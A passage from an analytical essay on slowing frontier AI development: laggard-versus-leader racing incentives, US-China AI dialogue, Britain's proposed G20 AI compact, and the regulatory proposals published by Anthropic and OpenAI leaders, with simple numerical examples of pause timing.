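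The United States currently restricts the technology China can buy, although it has licensed sales of some fairly advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200. A pact of this kind would instead require it to promise China more technology as long as China exercised restraint.

### Should the company behind stop first?

Most calls for a pause are addressed to the leaders in AI development, but there is also a case for a laggard to stop first, even if it is offered nothing in return. If the laggard can't win, racing only pushes the leader to hurry, which makes the leader more likely to lose control of what it builds. The laggard may be better off losing to a leader that has time to be careful.

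Suppose Birch values a safe win of its own at 1, a safe win by Alder at 0.4 and a disaster at 0. If Birch races, there is a 20% chance that the winner causes a disaster. If Birch stops and Alder uses the time for safety work, the chance is 5%. Stopping is then worth 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.38, while racing with no chance of winning is worth 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. Racing is worth more if Birch has a better chance of winning, so Birch should stop only if that chance is below 12.5%. If Birch dislikes Alder enough to value a safe win by Alder at only 0.1, it should stop only if its chance is below about 2%.

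Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that a party may concede once it discovers that it is far behind, which lowers the risk, while a party that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability. A mediator that could credibly tell a laggard how far behind it was might therefore lower the risk, but learning that it was close would encourage a laggard to keep racing.

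Birch's pause helps only if Alder responds by slowing down. For that to happen, Alder must be able to confirm that Birch has stopped, expect that it could restart in time if Birch resumed, and want the extra time for safety. If a third company were close behind, Alder would still have to keep going to stay ahead of it. Birch would also have to give up whatever it earns from being second. Companies such as Mistral and Alibaba can build a good business on models that are months behind the best, so they have much to lose by stopping even if they never expect to lead.

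### Developers that have not slowed down

Hassabis endorsed a slower pace in September, but Google has released models quickly since. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", which is one of the reasons Amodei gives for slowing down.

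Meta's leaders now share some of the worry. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, published an essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving". He wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, and that researchers would have to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither Wang, in his essay, nor Hassabis, in his endorsement, named a training run that his company would postpone.

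Some smaller companies object to the whole approach. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made the familiar charge that such rules would protect incumbents. He also said that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. A regulator that can stop a training run can also do so for political reasons or to favour one company. Courts and published criteria could reduce that danger, though they would slow the regulator.

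### Washington and Beijing

President Trump responded to the September proposal by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. He called AI "almost completely good" but acknowledged that it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

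Alberto reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global AI governance. The newspaper had grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wanted democratic countries to coordinate first and then approach authoritarian ones, while keeping advanced chips away from China. China would have to accept limits on its pace from the countries that were restricting its chip supply, whereas Stafford and Trager's laggard receives something in return for holding back.

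In late September, the two governments nevertheless agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

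Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each government warn the other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, he said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, and VOA's report gives only Bessent's account of it.

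Nothing on that list would slow either country's developers. A warning channel could still make later restraint easier, because each government would get used to telling the other about failures in its own systems. Shared testing methods would help too, since the two countries can't agree on a capability limit until they measure capability the same way. But in 1958 the nuclear powers agreed on how to detect tests, and they took five more years to sign a treaty. If the leading American developers paused, Chinese developers would need much less than five years to catch up.

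### Britain offers to mediate

In September the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. On 30 November Burnham said he wanted its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

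- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

He based his warning on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. It said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

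Britain has some of what a mediator needs. Its institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which gets about $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries, and he spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before his announcement. But China may doubt that a close American ally is neutral. Like the Vatican, Britain has little to offer or threaten either side with, and it lacks the Pope's moral authority over both parties.

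Timing is a more immediate problem. Burnham wants the compact signed at a summit in November 2027 but acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The summit is about a year away, which is at least as long as Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China. The institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which could give governments something to work on sooner. As described so far, the four guardrails cover safety, openness and inspection, and none limits speed.

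### The proposals of 30 November

Burnham spoke on the same day that Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders published their longer proposals. Amodei's is an outline for an American law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* goes through its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and report serious incidents.
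2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators access close to that of an employee.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
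5. Regulators block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. An agency sets the thresholds.

The fourth principle is the most specific. Amodei compares its wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. Suppose a developer's latest model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous model did, and building the next one takes four months if the developer can use the latest model from the start. With a 90-day wait, the developer works with the older model for three months and then needs two more to finish, so the job takes five months, or 25% longer. If the latest model makes research five times as fast, the same wait extends the job from four months to 6.4, an increase of 60%.

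The rule therefore causes little delay while AI contributes modestly to research, and more once AI does most of it. It can never delay a model by more than the length of the wait. But a company that needed each model to build the next could produce only about four generations a year, however fast research became. Anthropic's current 14-day wait would delay the model in the first example by about five days.

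The fifth principle is closer to a speed limit on AI as a whole, but Amodei proposes no thresholds. He would let an agency such as CAISSI, apparently the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set them. Its budget is about $10 million, so it would have to grow a great deal before it could judge when the largest AI companies must stop training.

Amodei also wants the law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts that the first two principles have enough force. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a company such as SpaceXAI or Meta couldn't game. Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts expect the plan to be too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to go further by pausing advanced AI development and banning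 superintelligence without waiting for 2027.

Altman and Brockman's proposed limits on superintelligence would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer could pass the first threshold only if people could still monitor what its models were doing. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

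They want shared standards so that cautious companies don't lose out, which makes outsiders central to their plan. But they name no enforcer, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They also accept that interpreting the standards will require "some degree of judgment", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. If each company makes that judgement for itself, the one that most wants to continue will probably judge most leniently.

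### A law for everyone or a pact among a few

Amodei's main argument for a law is that a single company that refuses to comply could endanger everyone, so compliance should be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. A voluntary pause depends heavily on Google joining, whereas a law would bind Google, Meta and SpaceXAI whether or not they wanted to take part. Companies also wouldn't have to guess what the others would do.

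An American law could not stop a company in China from training a model. It could keep that company's products out of the American market, but that matters less to a developer that earns most of its money at home or gives its models away. A law would therefore address only the first of the three rows in the table of leads. The five principles would have to be combined with chip controls or an agreement with China, and Amodei proposes both.

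A law may also take too long. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Amodei argued in September that companies should set standards together in the meantime, because legislation is slow and embedded evaluators could check whether companies follow voluntary standards.

A few willing developers could limit how much of their lead they lose by agreeing in advance when to stop holding back. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google believed they were nine months ahead of the nearest outsider. They could agree to pause for up to six months, but to resume earlier if an independent evaluator found that an outsider had come within four months of them. An outsider moving at the leaders' old pace would end the pause after five months. The three companies would know before they started how much of their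 lead they could lose at most, and the outsider couldn't count on the pause to overtake them.

Such a clause requires someone to measure the outsider's progress. That is fairly easy with open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, but much harder with a closed model that a company uses only internally. The evaluator would have to allow for a hidden lead by setting the limit higher, which would shorten the pause.

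A small group could also produce evidence that lawmakers lack. Nobody yet knows how much a 60-day wait would slow research or whether companies could evade it by calling their work safety research. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a start, and Amodei describes its measures as experiments that the company may change. If OpenAI and Google tried the same wait and let evaluators compare the results, Congress could write a better rule.

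For a pause of up to about three months, I think the case for starting with a few developers is stronger than the case for waiting for a law, provided that Google is one of them. They are far enough ahead of everyone else to pause that long without losing their lead, and they could begin long before Congress passed a law. The case for a law gets stronger as the pause gets longer, because each extra month gives participants more reason to leave and outsiders more reason to stay out. A slowdown of a year or more would probably need both a law covering all American developers and some restraint by China.
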